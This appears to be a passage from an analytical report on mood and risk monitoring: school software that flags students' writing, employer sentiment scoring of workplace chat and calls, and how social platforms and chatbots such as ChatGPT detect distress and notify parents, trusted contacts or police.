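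Sumner and colleagues, some of whom worked for Bark, also tested whether emotional tone helped predict these severe alerts. They compared 227 students who had triggered one between July 2019 and May 2020 with 1,135 similarly active students at the same schools. They scored the students' earlier messages with VADER, the word-list tool for sentiment analysis. After accounting for the other kinds of alert, they found no significant association between the average sentiment score and a later severe alert (an odds ratio of 0.82, where 1 means no association). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.27 to 2.52, so a sizeable link remains possible. Earlier alerts for depression and profanity did predict severe ones.

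Six of the 14 companies in O'Daffer's study reported that people review flagged material. According to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says that "trained safety professionals" remove false positives before it contacts a school. But students suing the Lawrence district allege that outside contractors do this work. Two companies said their own staff could respond to a crisis, including by contacting the police at their discretion.

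Staff at the company matter most at night. Twelve of the 14 companies offered round-the-clock monitoring, and 39% of teachers at monitored schools said the monitoring continues outside school hours. An alert sent only to a counsellor's inbox at 2 a.m. may go unread until morning, or until Monday. If the alert goes to the police, officers who have never met the student may turn up at the family's home.

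### What the alert records show

Companies rarely release their false-alarm rates, so the best figures come from districts that keep their own records. The AP obtained the Lawrence data through a public records request. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials considered almost two-thirds of them nonissues. Homework caused more than 200 of those false alarms, or roughly a quarter.

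On these figures, a little over one alert in three was about something real. That is better than the earlier base-rate calculation for depression would suggest, probably because officials could count any genuine concern and didn't need a diagnosis. The log contains only the students the software flagged, so it can't show how many students in trouble it missed. The figures also depend on the judgement of the officials, who may have dismissed some alerts too quickly.

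*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (The Seattle Times and The Associated Press, 2025) reports that Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district's enrolment, between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school, it issued alerts about roughly one in four students. One student there had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. Arts students may write more about dark subjects, which would be consistent with the number of false alarms from homework in Lawrence.

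Scanning also puts students' privacy at risk, however accurate it is. These systems copy the most troubling things students write, so a leak can be unusually harmful. *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* reports that a records request in Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents. The documents had no password, so anyone with the link could read them.

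The school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. Lurye reports that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities order a mental health examination of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. The figures come from officers' statements at public school board meetings. About one alert in seven led to an involuntary examination, a far higher share than one would expect if the alerts were mostly false alarms. But the programme may have received only the most serious alerts.

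We don't know whether those 72 students were better off. Some may have been close to a suicide attempt. An attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center told the AP that a very high number of children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. To judge fairly, we would need to know what the doctors found and how the students were doing a few months later.

### Jokes and deleted drafts

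In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account. They had teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican". When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied that they would "kill all the Mexico's". The school used Gaggle to monitor students' accounts, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

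Her mother blamed software that picks up words without looking at the context. But the sentence was literally a threat, and many people would also have flagged it if they had seen it out of context. The more serious failure came afterwards, when adults could have read the rest of the chat. A 2023 Tennessee law had made this harder by requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as a "teachable moment".

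Joshua Dunn's *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (2026) describes the case of a student in Marana, Arizona, whom court papers call N. M. He was at home drafting an email to his teacher about a bad grade. He typed several jokes on his school Chromebook and deleted them without sending any. In the last one he threatened to shoot up the school if he didn't get a better grade, and he read it aloud to his mother. Less than an hour later, the principal phoned her. She explained that it was a joke, and her son had no disciplinary record, but the school suspended him.

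The district uses Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly. It warns students that it scans all their email, but most people would probably think that means only email they send. At a school in West Palm Beach, Florida, Lightspeed Alert also caught a threatening message about a teacher that two students had typed and then deleted. A student journalist heard that staff took the students away about five minutes later.

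A deleted threat isn't always harmless, since a student who is planning violence might also delete one. But deleting it is weak evidence that the student meant it, and perhaps slight evidence that they didn't. Better software could show reviewers the whole conversation or mark the sentence as deleted. That would have made little difference in Marana, where the school punished the student even after a witness explained the joke.

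### Self-censorship, outing and unequal exposure

About half of students said in 2022 that they weren't comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew they were being monitored, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology. The figure measures comfort rather than behaviour, and some of what students hold back may be insults. But if they also avoid writing about distress, monitoring loses the information it depends on. A student who hears that a friend got into trouble for using the words "mental health" may well avoid the subject.

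In the same survey, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. This can happen even when the software has no classifier for sexuality. Suppose a student writes to a friend about being gay and afraid of her parents, and the software flags the message for self-harm. A counsellor reads it and phones the parents, who may learn that she is gay when they ask what she wrote.

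The share of LGBTQ+ students whom monitoring exposed is probably much lower than 29%, because 30 people can all know the same exposed student, but the survey question can't show how much lower. In 2025 the Center for Democracy & Technology still considered outing, discipline and police contact significant problems, though none had become more common since the 2023–24 school year. The Center's *Out of Step* (2025) describes its survey about that year, which covered 1,316 high school students between June and August 2024.

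Education Week (2023) reports that LGBTQ+ students described more discipline as a result of monitoring than other students did. Special education teachers, and teachers at schools with Title I funding (federal money for schools with many low-income families), were more likely to know of a student contacted by police because of monitoring. These reports rely on memory, and staff at such schools may know of more police contact for other reasons.

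O'Daffer and colleagues and the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022) both point out that students who have only a school device are also more exposed. A student whose only computer is a school Chromebook does her homework, searches for help and talks to friends on a device that the school can monitor at night, whereas one with her own phone and laptop can keep her private messages off the school's systems. She may also find it harder to challenge an alert. Gaggle wrongly detected nudity in a Lawrence photography class's work and deleted the photos from the students' Google Drives before they could contest the alert. Students who had backups on their own devices could show that the alarm was false.

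In the 2025 survey, students whose schools monitored personal devices were more likely to report most of the consequences, including contact from the police, than students whose schools monitored school devices. The two groups (276 and 774 students) overlapped, and schools that monitor personal devices may be stricter in other ways.

Scanning may also produce more false positives for Black students, which O'Daffer and colleagues list as a possible harm. The classifiers that misread African American Vernacular English as angry show how this could happen. But the school products are built to detect threats and self-harm rather than anger, so their error rates could be quite different. Districts would have to record false alarms by race to find out.

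### Staff who want the alerts

Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If even a few of those students would otherwise have died, many people would accept several hundred conversations prompted by false alarms. Anne Costello, a member of the school board, made roughly this argument in July 2024 when she spoke of a trade "for the greater good".

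Some staff value even the false alarms. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at a Vancouver high school, said that alerts let her meet students she might not otherwise have met. A student may feel quite differently about such a meeting if it was prompted by a private message that the counsellor shouldn't have. But when a skilled counsellor handles it kindly, a mistaken alert might do little harm and occasionally reveal a problem that the software hadn't detected.

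Supporters also point out that the usual alternative, asking students, misses those who don't want to tell anyone. Students may write to a friend what they wouldn't tell an adult. Sumner and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 18.8% of American high school students reported having seriously considered a suicide attempt. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) says administrators have turned to this software partly because they lack money and staff. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed told the AP that the software helps understaffed schools be "proactive rather than punitive".

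Staff shortages can also make the software less effective. More alerts won't improve suicide prevention if a school doesn't have enough mental health counsellors, Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher at RAND, said in a Newsday report. Suppose a counsellor has ten free hours a week and each alert takes an hour to follow up. If she received thirty alerts a week, a third of them real, she could follow up only ten. If she couldn't tell which ones were urgent, she would reach only three or four of the ten students with a real problem, and have no time left for students who came to her on their own.

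In the 2021–22 school year, 63% of both parents and students thought the benefits of monitoring outweighed the risks, but Education Week reports that support had fallen by 2023. RAND interviewed parents, advocates and school staff for a 2023 report and found that monitoring could be one useful way to prevent suicide. Interviewees also worried about data security, oversight and the lack of research on accuracy, according to K-12 Dive.

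Companies publish much larger claims. According to Business Insider, one company said that in one week it had found 5,000 cases of students at risk of suicide or self-harm. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, notes that the industry claims to have saved thousands of students' lives. A company can count how often its software finds alarming text, but not how many of the students who wrote it would have died without an alert. Some would have told a friend or a parent, and most people who think about suicide don't die by it.

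### The missing trial

No controlled study has shown that school monitoring reduces suicides or suicide attempts. The AP found no independent study showing that it measurably lowered suicide rates or violence, and RAND's 2023 report found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Hardly anyone has tested monitoring, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that it fails.

In Sumner's study, students with five or more kinds of earlier alert had about 79 times the odds of a later severe self-harm alert, compared with students who had none. But Bark's software generated both the earlier alerts and the later one. A student who writes openly on a school account will probably trigger more alerts of every kind, including severe ones, than an equally distressed student who doesn't. Human reviewers confirmed the severe alerts, which makes simple software errors less likely. But they had no hospital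 records or other evidence of an attempt, and all the students were at monitored schools, so the study couldn't measure any benefit from monitoring.

A trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in a yearly rate from p₁ to p₂ with the usual 5% significance test, each group needs about this many students:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose that 10 in 100,000 students die by suicide each year and that monitoring prevents a fifth of those deaths. A trial would need about 3.5 million students in each group to detect the difference. Even the more than 5 million children Bark covered when Sumner's study appeared would be too few. Suicide attempts are far more common than deaths. If 5% of students attempt suicide in a year and monitoring lowers this to 4%, about 6,700 students per group would be enough. Both sets of rates are illustrative, and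 a real trial would need several times as many students, because it would have to assign whole schools and students at the same school tend to be alike.

A few large districts could still run such a trial. A district that has just bought a product could switch it on in half of its schools, chosen at random, and in the others a year later. Researchers could then use anonymous surveys to compare how many students in each group had attempted suicide and how many had asked an adult for help. The answers about asking for help would show whether self-censorship cancels out some of the benefit.

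### Lawsuits

The Lawrence case is the furthest advanced of those described here. Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025. According to a summary of their complaint in The Budget (2025), Lawrence High School's student newspaper, the district has scanned every student's school account around the clock since November 2023 without individual suspicion. The students argue that this violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fourth, which bans unreasonable searches. Several are journalists, and they say the district promised to exempt their reporting files but never did.

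The district replied that the flagged material wasn't protected speech, because it could involve obscenity, child pornography, threats or crimes, and that flagging it didn't restrict anyone's speech (Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*). The first argument is hard to apply to homework, and the second applies better to a flagged essay than to the photographs that Gaggle deleted.

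The district signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle in 2023 and let it end in summer 2025 (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*). It then switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing the change. Its lawyers argued that the switch should end the lawsuit. Judge Kathryn Vratil disagreed, writing that apart from the switch the district had not "ceased or altered their challenged behavior" (Cuyler Dunn, *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*).

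The student journalists had also asked for contracts and internal messages about the switch, and waited months for them. Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith. In summer 2026 she ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for breaking the state's open records law. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a jury trial is due in January 2027. No court has yet decided whether the monitoring itself is constitutional.

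After losing its appeals against the suspension, N. M.'s family sued the Marana district, and the case is before a state trial court in Arizona. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Mahanoy v. B. L.* that schools have limited authority over what students say off campus, so Joshua Dunn expects the family to have a strong case. The district can answer that the student was using its laptop and email account, and that it had warned him about scanning. The court may therefore have to decide whether a student who drafts an email at home on a school device counts as off campus.

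## What happens when employers analyse workers' messages?

School monitoring products mostly look for content such as threats or self-harm. Employers can buy similar software, but some of it also scores mood. Axios' *What your office knows about you* (2019) reported that email monitoring could already scan every message for emotional cues that someone was likely to quit.

### Scores for teams and scores for messages

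Aware, which the security company Mimecast acquired, is one of the better-documented systems for analysing workplace chat. According to Schwenke's *Slack Sentiment Analysis*, an article on Mimecast's website, it collects messages from the chat service Slack, scores each one as positive, negative or neutral, and combines the scores into reports. Mimecast's *Aware* help page describes the result as a measure of mood, feeling and emotion. But the system performs sentiment analysis, so a frightened team and a furious one could get the same score.

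Aware scores toxic speech separately. An undated Aware leaflet shows the difference between negative and toxic speech with two messages about a company initiative. In one, the sender calls the initiative "poor" and says it "could use some work", which counts as negative but not toxic. In the other, the sender swears about it and wants someone fired, which counts as toxic. Polite criticism therefore lowers the mood score, even if the critic is content.

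Lists of Aware's customers are weak evidence of how many employers score workers' mood. In *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI*, Field reports that, according to Aware, Walmart, T-Mobile, Chevron and Starbucks use its technology for governance, risk and compliance. AstraZeneca said that it doesn't use Aware to monitor sentiment. Delta was the only company Field names that confirmed it does.

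Broad estimates of how many employers infer emotions aren't much help. The Conversation's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* says that over half of large US employers use AI to infer workers' internal states. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) cites an estimate that nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor employees in any way. If both were right, about three in four companies that monitor staff would be inferring emotions. The first figure probably relies on a very broad definition of inferring internal states.

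Jeff Schumann, Aware's chief executive, told Field that the company's analytics tool can't flag employees by name. A separate tool for investigations can name them to human resources, for example if they write a message that breaks a policy on violent threats or bullying.

When a message matches a policy in Microsoft's Communication Compliance, the software marks it as positive, negative or neutral. Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts* tells reviewers to prioritise the negative ones. This could delay the review of harassment that is worded pleasantly. "Smile for me, gorgeous" might score as positive, while a colleague's angry reply could score as negative and be reviewed first.

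Other companies sell alerts based on tone. *AB 1883* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to restrict emotion inference at work, quotes a description of Teramind, whose clients can set thresholds for alerts about toxic language or tone. Mimecast's *Secure your data with real-time employee listening* promotes sentiment analysis for finding insider threats.

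Employers can also apply sentiment analysis to comments in staff surveys, and Gallup's survey service includes it. The technology is much the same, but people who write survey comments know they are addressing their employer.

### Call centres, headsets and patents

Call centres may score the sound of an agent's voice, the words or both. MetLife has for years used software that monitors energy, pace and tone, and shows a coffee cup on the screen if the agent sounds tired, according to Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*. The California committee describes systems that grade recorded calls and prompt workers during calls to sound happier or show more empathy.

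Software scores the words in a call by transcribing it and then classifying the transcript much as it would a chat message. The transcript doesn't preserve tone of voice, so "I completely understand how frustrating that is" gets the same score whether the agent sounds kind or bored. If the score covers both sides of the call, it also depends on the customer, so an agent who handles cancellations will probably score worse than an equally polite one who takes new orders.

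Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes how employers can now monitor the content of phone calls, the rate of keystrokes and the pitch of conversations with customers. It opens with Patty, a headset assistant that Burger King was testing in 500 US restaurants, according to Durbin's *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (2026). Patty can record when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share this with managers. Burger King says the purpose is coaching, not scoring individuals. This is closer to matching a keyword list than to recognising emotion, because a worker can say all three phrases while feeling miserable.

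Patents are weaker evidence of what employers do, because most never become products. The Irish Times lists a Microsoft filing on body language and facial expressions in meetings, an Amazon filing on emotions in the voice and an Nvidia filing on emotions in audio. *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (Toohey, 2026) describes a device that would record its wearer all day and guess how they feel. According to these reports, the inventions rely on faces, bodies, voices and surroundings, but employers can already buy a product that scores written messages.

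### How a team average can expose one person

Suppose six people work for a manager, and their average mood score is 7.0 out of 10. Five of them form a sub-team with an average of 8.0. The six scores add up to 42 and the five add up to 40, so the sixth person's score is 2. Anyone who can see both averages can work this out, even though both groups have at least five people.

Companies that run staff surveys usually hide results for very small groups. The minimums below come from Qualtrics' *Confidentiality Overview (EX)*, Microsoft's *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports*, Gallup's *Are there times when I won’t receive a report*, Workday's *Are My Answers Confidential?* and a help page from 15Five.

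| Survey product | Fewest responses for a score | Related rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qualtrics | 5 by default | Also 5 for written comments |
| Microsoft Viva Glint | 5 by default | 10 for written comments |
| 15Five | 5 by default | Administrators can lower it to 3 |
| Gallup | 4 by default | Sentiment analysis requires more |
| Workday Peakon | Employer decides, at least 3 | Comments appear exactly as written |

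A minimum group size of five doesn't stop someone from working out a smaller group's results by subtraction. Viva Glint therefore hides a second group when showing it would expose a small one, unless the second group has at least 400 responses. One person can move an average of 400 responses by at most 0.25 points on a 100-point scale, so rounding would usually hide that person's answer. Qualtrics offers similar protection, but an administrator has to turn it on.

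Written comments are harder to protect. A complaint about "the only night shift without a supervisor" may identify its writer to everyone who knows the rota. Confidential surveys aren't necessarily anonymous. Microsoft's *How Viva Glint protects your privacy* says that if an employer allows the export of raw answers, a limited number of people in that organisation can see who gave which answer.

Daily changes in a team's average chat score can also hint at one member's score. Suppose a team of 12 has an average of 6.5, which rises to 7.0 when one member goes on leave. If the others' scores stayed the same, her score was 1. In reality, their scores would vary too, so the manager could make only a rough guess, but might still act on it.

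An average over a group's messages may also reflect very few people. If one person writes half of the messages, they account for half of the score. According to Mimecast, Aware's reports on chosen sets of users include a ranking of those who write most. Even if the ranking contains no names, colleagues often know who is at the top.

Aware's drill-down features help a manager find out why a score fell, but they also narrow the search to fewer people. Mimecast explains that clicking a point on the mood graph shows which groups contributed most. From a report, a user with the right permissions can open the public messages behind the score. Mimecast's guide to groups says that a word needs at least ten mentions before it gets a score, but it mentions no minimum number of people, so one person could supply all ten.

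It is also unclear how much private conversation the scores include. Schwenke writes that Aware bases its sentiment analysis on public channels. But Mimecast describes the sentiment indicator as including private groups, and its *Aware 2.0* says that reports can separate private groups, direct messages or a specific group. Aware may score private conversations and show only public ones, or the product may have changed.

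Personal details make it even easier to identify someone. According to Field, a typical Aware customer has about 30,000 employees and can add their age, location, division, tenure or job function to the analysis. If a company that size had 10 locations, 10 job functions, 5 age bands and 4 tenure bands, there would be 2,000 possible combinations, with an average of 15 employees in each. Employees wouldn't be spread evenly, so many combinations would contain only one or two people, who could be identified even if the report left out their names.

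### Writing for the score

The office worker who typed "great, another Monday, I'm dead" could easily improve her score without any change in her mood. She could delete "I'm dead", add an exclamation mark and complain to her friends on her own phone.

*When machines misread our feelings* (Institute for the Future of Work, 2025) argues that employees may feign positivity once software measures and ranks their emotions. The essay gives no data on how many do so, but they have a clear incentive if the score affects their bonus or their manager's opinion of them. In service jobs, where employers already expect a friendly manner, a score can push employees to use set phrases. An agent might apologise to every caller, even one who only reported a change of address. Employees who reply in writing can use a language model to add the required warmth within seconds.

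Managers also have an incentive to discourage complaints. Mimecast suggests using the sentiment indicator to find groups that aren't close enough to the company's "desired indicator". A manager whose group falls short can fix the workload, but it is quicker to ask everyone to keep complaints out of the chat.

A small change in where workers complain can greatly change the share of negative messages an employer measures. Suppose a team writes 300 work messages a week, of which 45 are negative. If the team moves 30 of those complaints to a private app, the negative share at work falls from 15% to under 6%. An executive looking at the graph might conclude that a new wellbeing programme had worked.

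Software can also misread jokes and slang. Schwenke notes that younger people increasingly use a skull emoji where others would use a laughing face. If software treated the skull as a sign of distress, they would learn to avoid it, even though they were having fun. Schwenke also reports that, according to Aware's own researchers, people disagree about the sentiment of messages about 15% of the time, so the "near-human" performance that Mimecast advertises is an imperfect standard.

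### Stress, trust and performance

Most research on the effects of monitoring looks at monitoring in general, such as cameras, activity tracking or close supervision. Studies of electronic monitoring tend to find that monitored workers are slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied with their jobs, with no clear gain in performance on average. Part of the link with stress may be because employers monitor stressful jobs more closely.

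The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, cites one study in which workers at a Chinese factory became more productive when their bosses could not see them. The study concluded that nervous workers were less creative and efficient. IPPR (2023), a British think tank, also argues that surveillance can lead to poor outcomes, and discusses resistance and counterproductive behaviour among monitored workers. Neither finding shows how scoring messages for mood affects workers. Factory workers can see a supervisor watching them, whereas many office workers may forget that software is scoring their chat messages, or may never have known.

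Employees who don't know their messages are being analysed might be spared some stress, but they would trust their employer less if they found out later. Schwenke also claims that sentiment tracking shows employees that their opinions matter, which it can't do if they don't know about it.

There is less evidence on emotion inference itself. *Emotion AI Will Not Fix the Workplace* argues that much of what people find harmful about the technology is what its supporters say it will improve. It cites a study that interviewed 14 American job seekers about their experience of job interviews that used emotion AI, some of which were on video. They described inaccurate judgements, loss of privacy and psychological harm. A study of 14 people can identify kinds of harm but not how common they are, and being assessed in a job interview differs from having years of ordinary messages analysed.

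Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told Field that using AI to decide what counts as risky behaviour has a "chilling effect" on what people say at work. This is plausible, but a fair test would have to separate the effect of mood scoring from the effect of being recorded. An employer could compare teams whose messages it only archives with similar teams whose messages it also scores, after telling both exactly what it does. If stress rose equally in both, recording would be the more likely cause.

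The effect may also depend on what managers do with the scores. Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring at Syracuse University, told the Irish Times that he expects less resistance if employers involve workers in the decision. He thought cameras that track expressions could be useful if employers never used them for negative feedback. Workers would have to trust employers to stick to that, which is difficult if the same company later makes redundancies.

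### Would something simpler do?

Employers have understandable reasons to want this information. Schwenke says that executives sometimes learn of a problem only when good employees start to leave. In HRD's *Can AI really measure how your employees feel?*, Ani Huang, who represents chief human resources officers, says that emotion AI might identify someone who needs help before things get really bad. In the same article, the employment lawyer Jennifer Rubin advises employers to ask whether they could achieve the same goal another way.

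A survey would often be enough to measure morale. If 400 randomly chosen employees say whether they support a new policy, the result will usually be within 5 percentage points of the figure for the whole workforce, provided that those who answer resemble those who don't. A company can send a two-question survey in the morning and have most of the answers by evening. Schwenke's objection that surveys can introduce bias is fair, but chat data is biased too. A retailer's head office may send most of the messages while its shop staff hardly use the chat.

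Chat analysis can show changes in mood between surveys and point to topics that nobody thought to ask about. Forrester's *AI Will Rewrite Employee Experience, And Deep Listening Shows How* claims that analysing existing messages produces "exponentially more insight" than surveys and that current software can distinguish burnout from ordinary stress. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the tests against writers' own feelings, in which broad distinctions were much more reliable than fine ones. A company could get much of the benefit by counting topics in public channels, without scoring mood or analysing private messages.

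Predicting who will resign is a poorer use of employees' messages. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employees will resign in the coming year, and software flags 60 of them along with 180 of the other 900. Three-quarters of the flagged employees would be staying. Deloitte's *Ethical use of collaboration and sentiment data* warns that a manager "cannot unsee" a label such as flight risk. If the manager then gives training and promotions to other people, the flagged employee may resign as a result. The company would learn more about why people leave from exit interviews and pay comparisons, without having to predict who will resign.

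Harassment is a stronger reason to read messages, because victims may fear retaliation and not use even a confidential complaint channel. But software can look for slurs, sexual comments and threats without estimating anyone's mood, and a message can be harassing even if its tone is cheerful. The employer would still need the complaint channel for harassment that happens in person or on private phones.

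In customer service, mood scores are at best an indirect measure of what the employer wants. The company can measure that more directly by asking customers whether the agent solved their problem and counting how many had to call again. Transcripts are still useful when a customer complains, because a supervisor can read what both people said. If many calls turn hostile, transcripts may also show that the cause is something like a confusing bill, which empathy training won't fix.

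Detecting burnout is employers' most sympathetic reason for analysing messages, but it is also where scores for individuals are least reliable. The earlier arithmetic on depression suggests that most alerts about individuals would be wrong, and an exhausted employee may write less, leaving less text to analyse. Anonymous questionnaires and records of overtime and unfilled posts can show which departments are struggling. Schwenke says that a telecoms company used sentiment analysis to reduce burnout among its call-centre staff, but gives no figures.

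An employer can use the same tool for different purposes in a crisis. Mimecast describes a pharmaceutical company that employed both Russians and Ukrainians when war broke out in 2022. The company turned to Aware partly to make sure its staff felt safe and partly to stop rumours and gossip. An employee afraid for her family might have welcomed the first purpose, but the second would have given her good reason to write more carefully.

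## What do social platforms and chatbots infer about their users' moods?

Employers mostly score what people have already written, but a social platform can also change what its users see and measure how their writing changes. Facebook did this to 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Its software used a word list to mark posts as positive or negative, then hid some of the positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative posts from another.

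Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, by about one word in every thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The researchers called this emotional contagion, but they had measured only the words people used, which may not match how they felt. Someone whose friends seem glum, for example, may keep good news to themselves out of tact. Many people were angry mainly because Facebook hadn't asked users for permission. The researchers had treated acceptance of the company's data policy as consent.

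In 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that Facebook's Australian office had prepared for a large bank. According to the newspaper, Facebook claimed in the document that it could tell when teenagers felt "insecure", "worthless" or in need of a confidence boost. Facebook replied that it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and had never guided any advertising. The leak shows that Facebook staff offered an advertiser insight into teenagers' moods, but not that anyone bought ads on that basis.

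Facebook expanded its suicide-detection programme to most of the world in November 2017. Software scored posts and live videos for signs of suicidal intent, partly by looking for comments from friends such as "are you OK?". Employees reviewed the highest-scoring cases and could send the user helpline details or ask the emergency services to visit. A year later, Facebook said it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people. It didn't say how many of them had been in danger, or how many people the software had missed.

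Facebook left the European Union out of its suicide-risk detection system because data protection law there usually requires explicit consent to use health information. A score that estimates suicide risk from ordinary posts is arguably health information, even if the user never mentions an illness. In 2020 the company introduced a reduced version in the EU, which could automatically hide or remove posts about suicide but didn't refer users to reviewers who might call for help.

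Little is public about how well platforms' detectors work today. One known weakness is that users adapt to them. *Mental Health Detection*, a chapter of an online textbook on social media ethics, notes that people now write "unalive" to avoid software that detects and sometimes removes talk of suicide. A large language model will easily recognise that word, but it may not recognise a new one that a group of friends invents.

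A platform could also show its mood estimates to users. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (Su, Zierau and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a prototype that showed participants the emotional tone of their own or other people's comments during a simulated discussion of abortion. Participants became more aware of their emotions and wrote less hate speech, but they expressed more anger, fear and sadness. The effects were modest, and only 103 of the study's 211 participants took part in the main experiment.

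### Why chatbot conversations reveal more

People write posts for an audience and often leave out context that would help a reader understand the post. Chatbot users have no visible audience, and their conversations may run to hundreds of messages. They often explain what happened, how they feel about it and what they are thinking of doing. The chatbot can ask questions, and the company that runs it can analyse the whole conversation.

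Conversations with chatbots remove several causes of error. When an office worker types "great, another Monday, I'm dead" to a chatbot, the software may already have her account of Friday's argument with her manager. Tests against speakers' own ratings also suggest that language is a better guide to feelings when the subject matters to the speaker. But people also use chatbots to write fiction, play characters and ask questions for a friend, which creates new sources of error.

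Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of American teenagers surveyed in autumn 2025 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Some users confide only in a chatbot. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told the station that someone who intends to die needs to reach a person trained to assess the risk, and that chatbots don't arrange this.

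### From a message to a notice

Among chatbot companies, OpenAI has published the most detail about how it responds to signs of distress. It first uses software to scan users' messages for signs of risk, such as a plan for suicide, and it scans for planned violence in a similar way.

Some risks only become visible across several conversations. A question about medicine doses might seem harmless on its own, but not if the user wrote about wanting to die a week earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs so that ChatGPT can take them into account in a new chat. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited but unspecified time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

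In OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a summary could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal in a later, unrelated conversation, and OpenAI doesn't describe any way for the user to see or correct it.

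The software then changes its reply. ChatGPT directs users who express suicidal intent to the 988 lifeline in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and a directory of helplines elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. In 2025 the company also began moving some conversations to a slower model that followed its safety policies more closely. A spokesperson told the Oman Observer that signs of self-harm, suicide or psychosis would trigger the switch. Anthropic also offers helplines to users of its chatbot, Claude, through a banner that appears when a classifier detects suicide risk in a conversation.

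For some users, the case then goes to a human reviewer. Parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's since September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, available since May 2026, that lets adults nominate a friend or relative as a contact. When the software detects a serious concern about an enrolled adult, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. Reviewers then decide whether to send the notice, and OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

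The table combines those rules with OpenAI's policy on violence and the rules in its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* as of late October 2026.

| Recipient | Reason for the notice | Human review first | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent of a linked teenager | Serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating | Yes | Type of concern and advice, no chat text |
| Parent of a linked teenager | OpenAI closes the account over violence | Procedure may differ | Type of concern and the closure, no chat text |
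| Trusted Contact of an adult | Serious concern about self-harm | Yes | That self-harm came up, no chat text |
| Police | Imminent and credible risk to others | Yes | Not specified |

The reasons in the table are kinds of danger, not moods. OpenAI doesn't intend the alerts about violence to cover fiction, gaming or general anger.

The police row concerns danger to other people. In August 2025, OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. It has since said it might contact the emergency services about a teenager in immediate danger if it couldn't reach a parent. For adults, OpenAI's published procedure relies on ChatGPT urging the user to call for help and on the user's Trusted Contact, if there is one.

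OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so we can't tell how many concerned planned violence or how many proved justified. Still, given ChatGPT's size, the figure suggests a very high threshold for referrals. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence.

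### Where the procedure can fail

Most of these notices work only if somebody has set them up. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that ChatGPT moves users into a teenage mode if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if software estimates that they are under 18. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* points out that teenagers who haven't linked their account to a parent get this mode without the parental notices. Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, the parent is told, but the safety notices stop.

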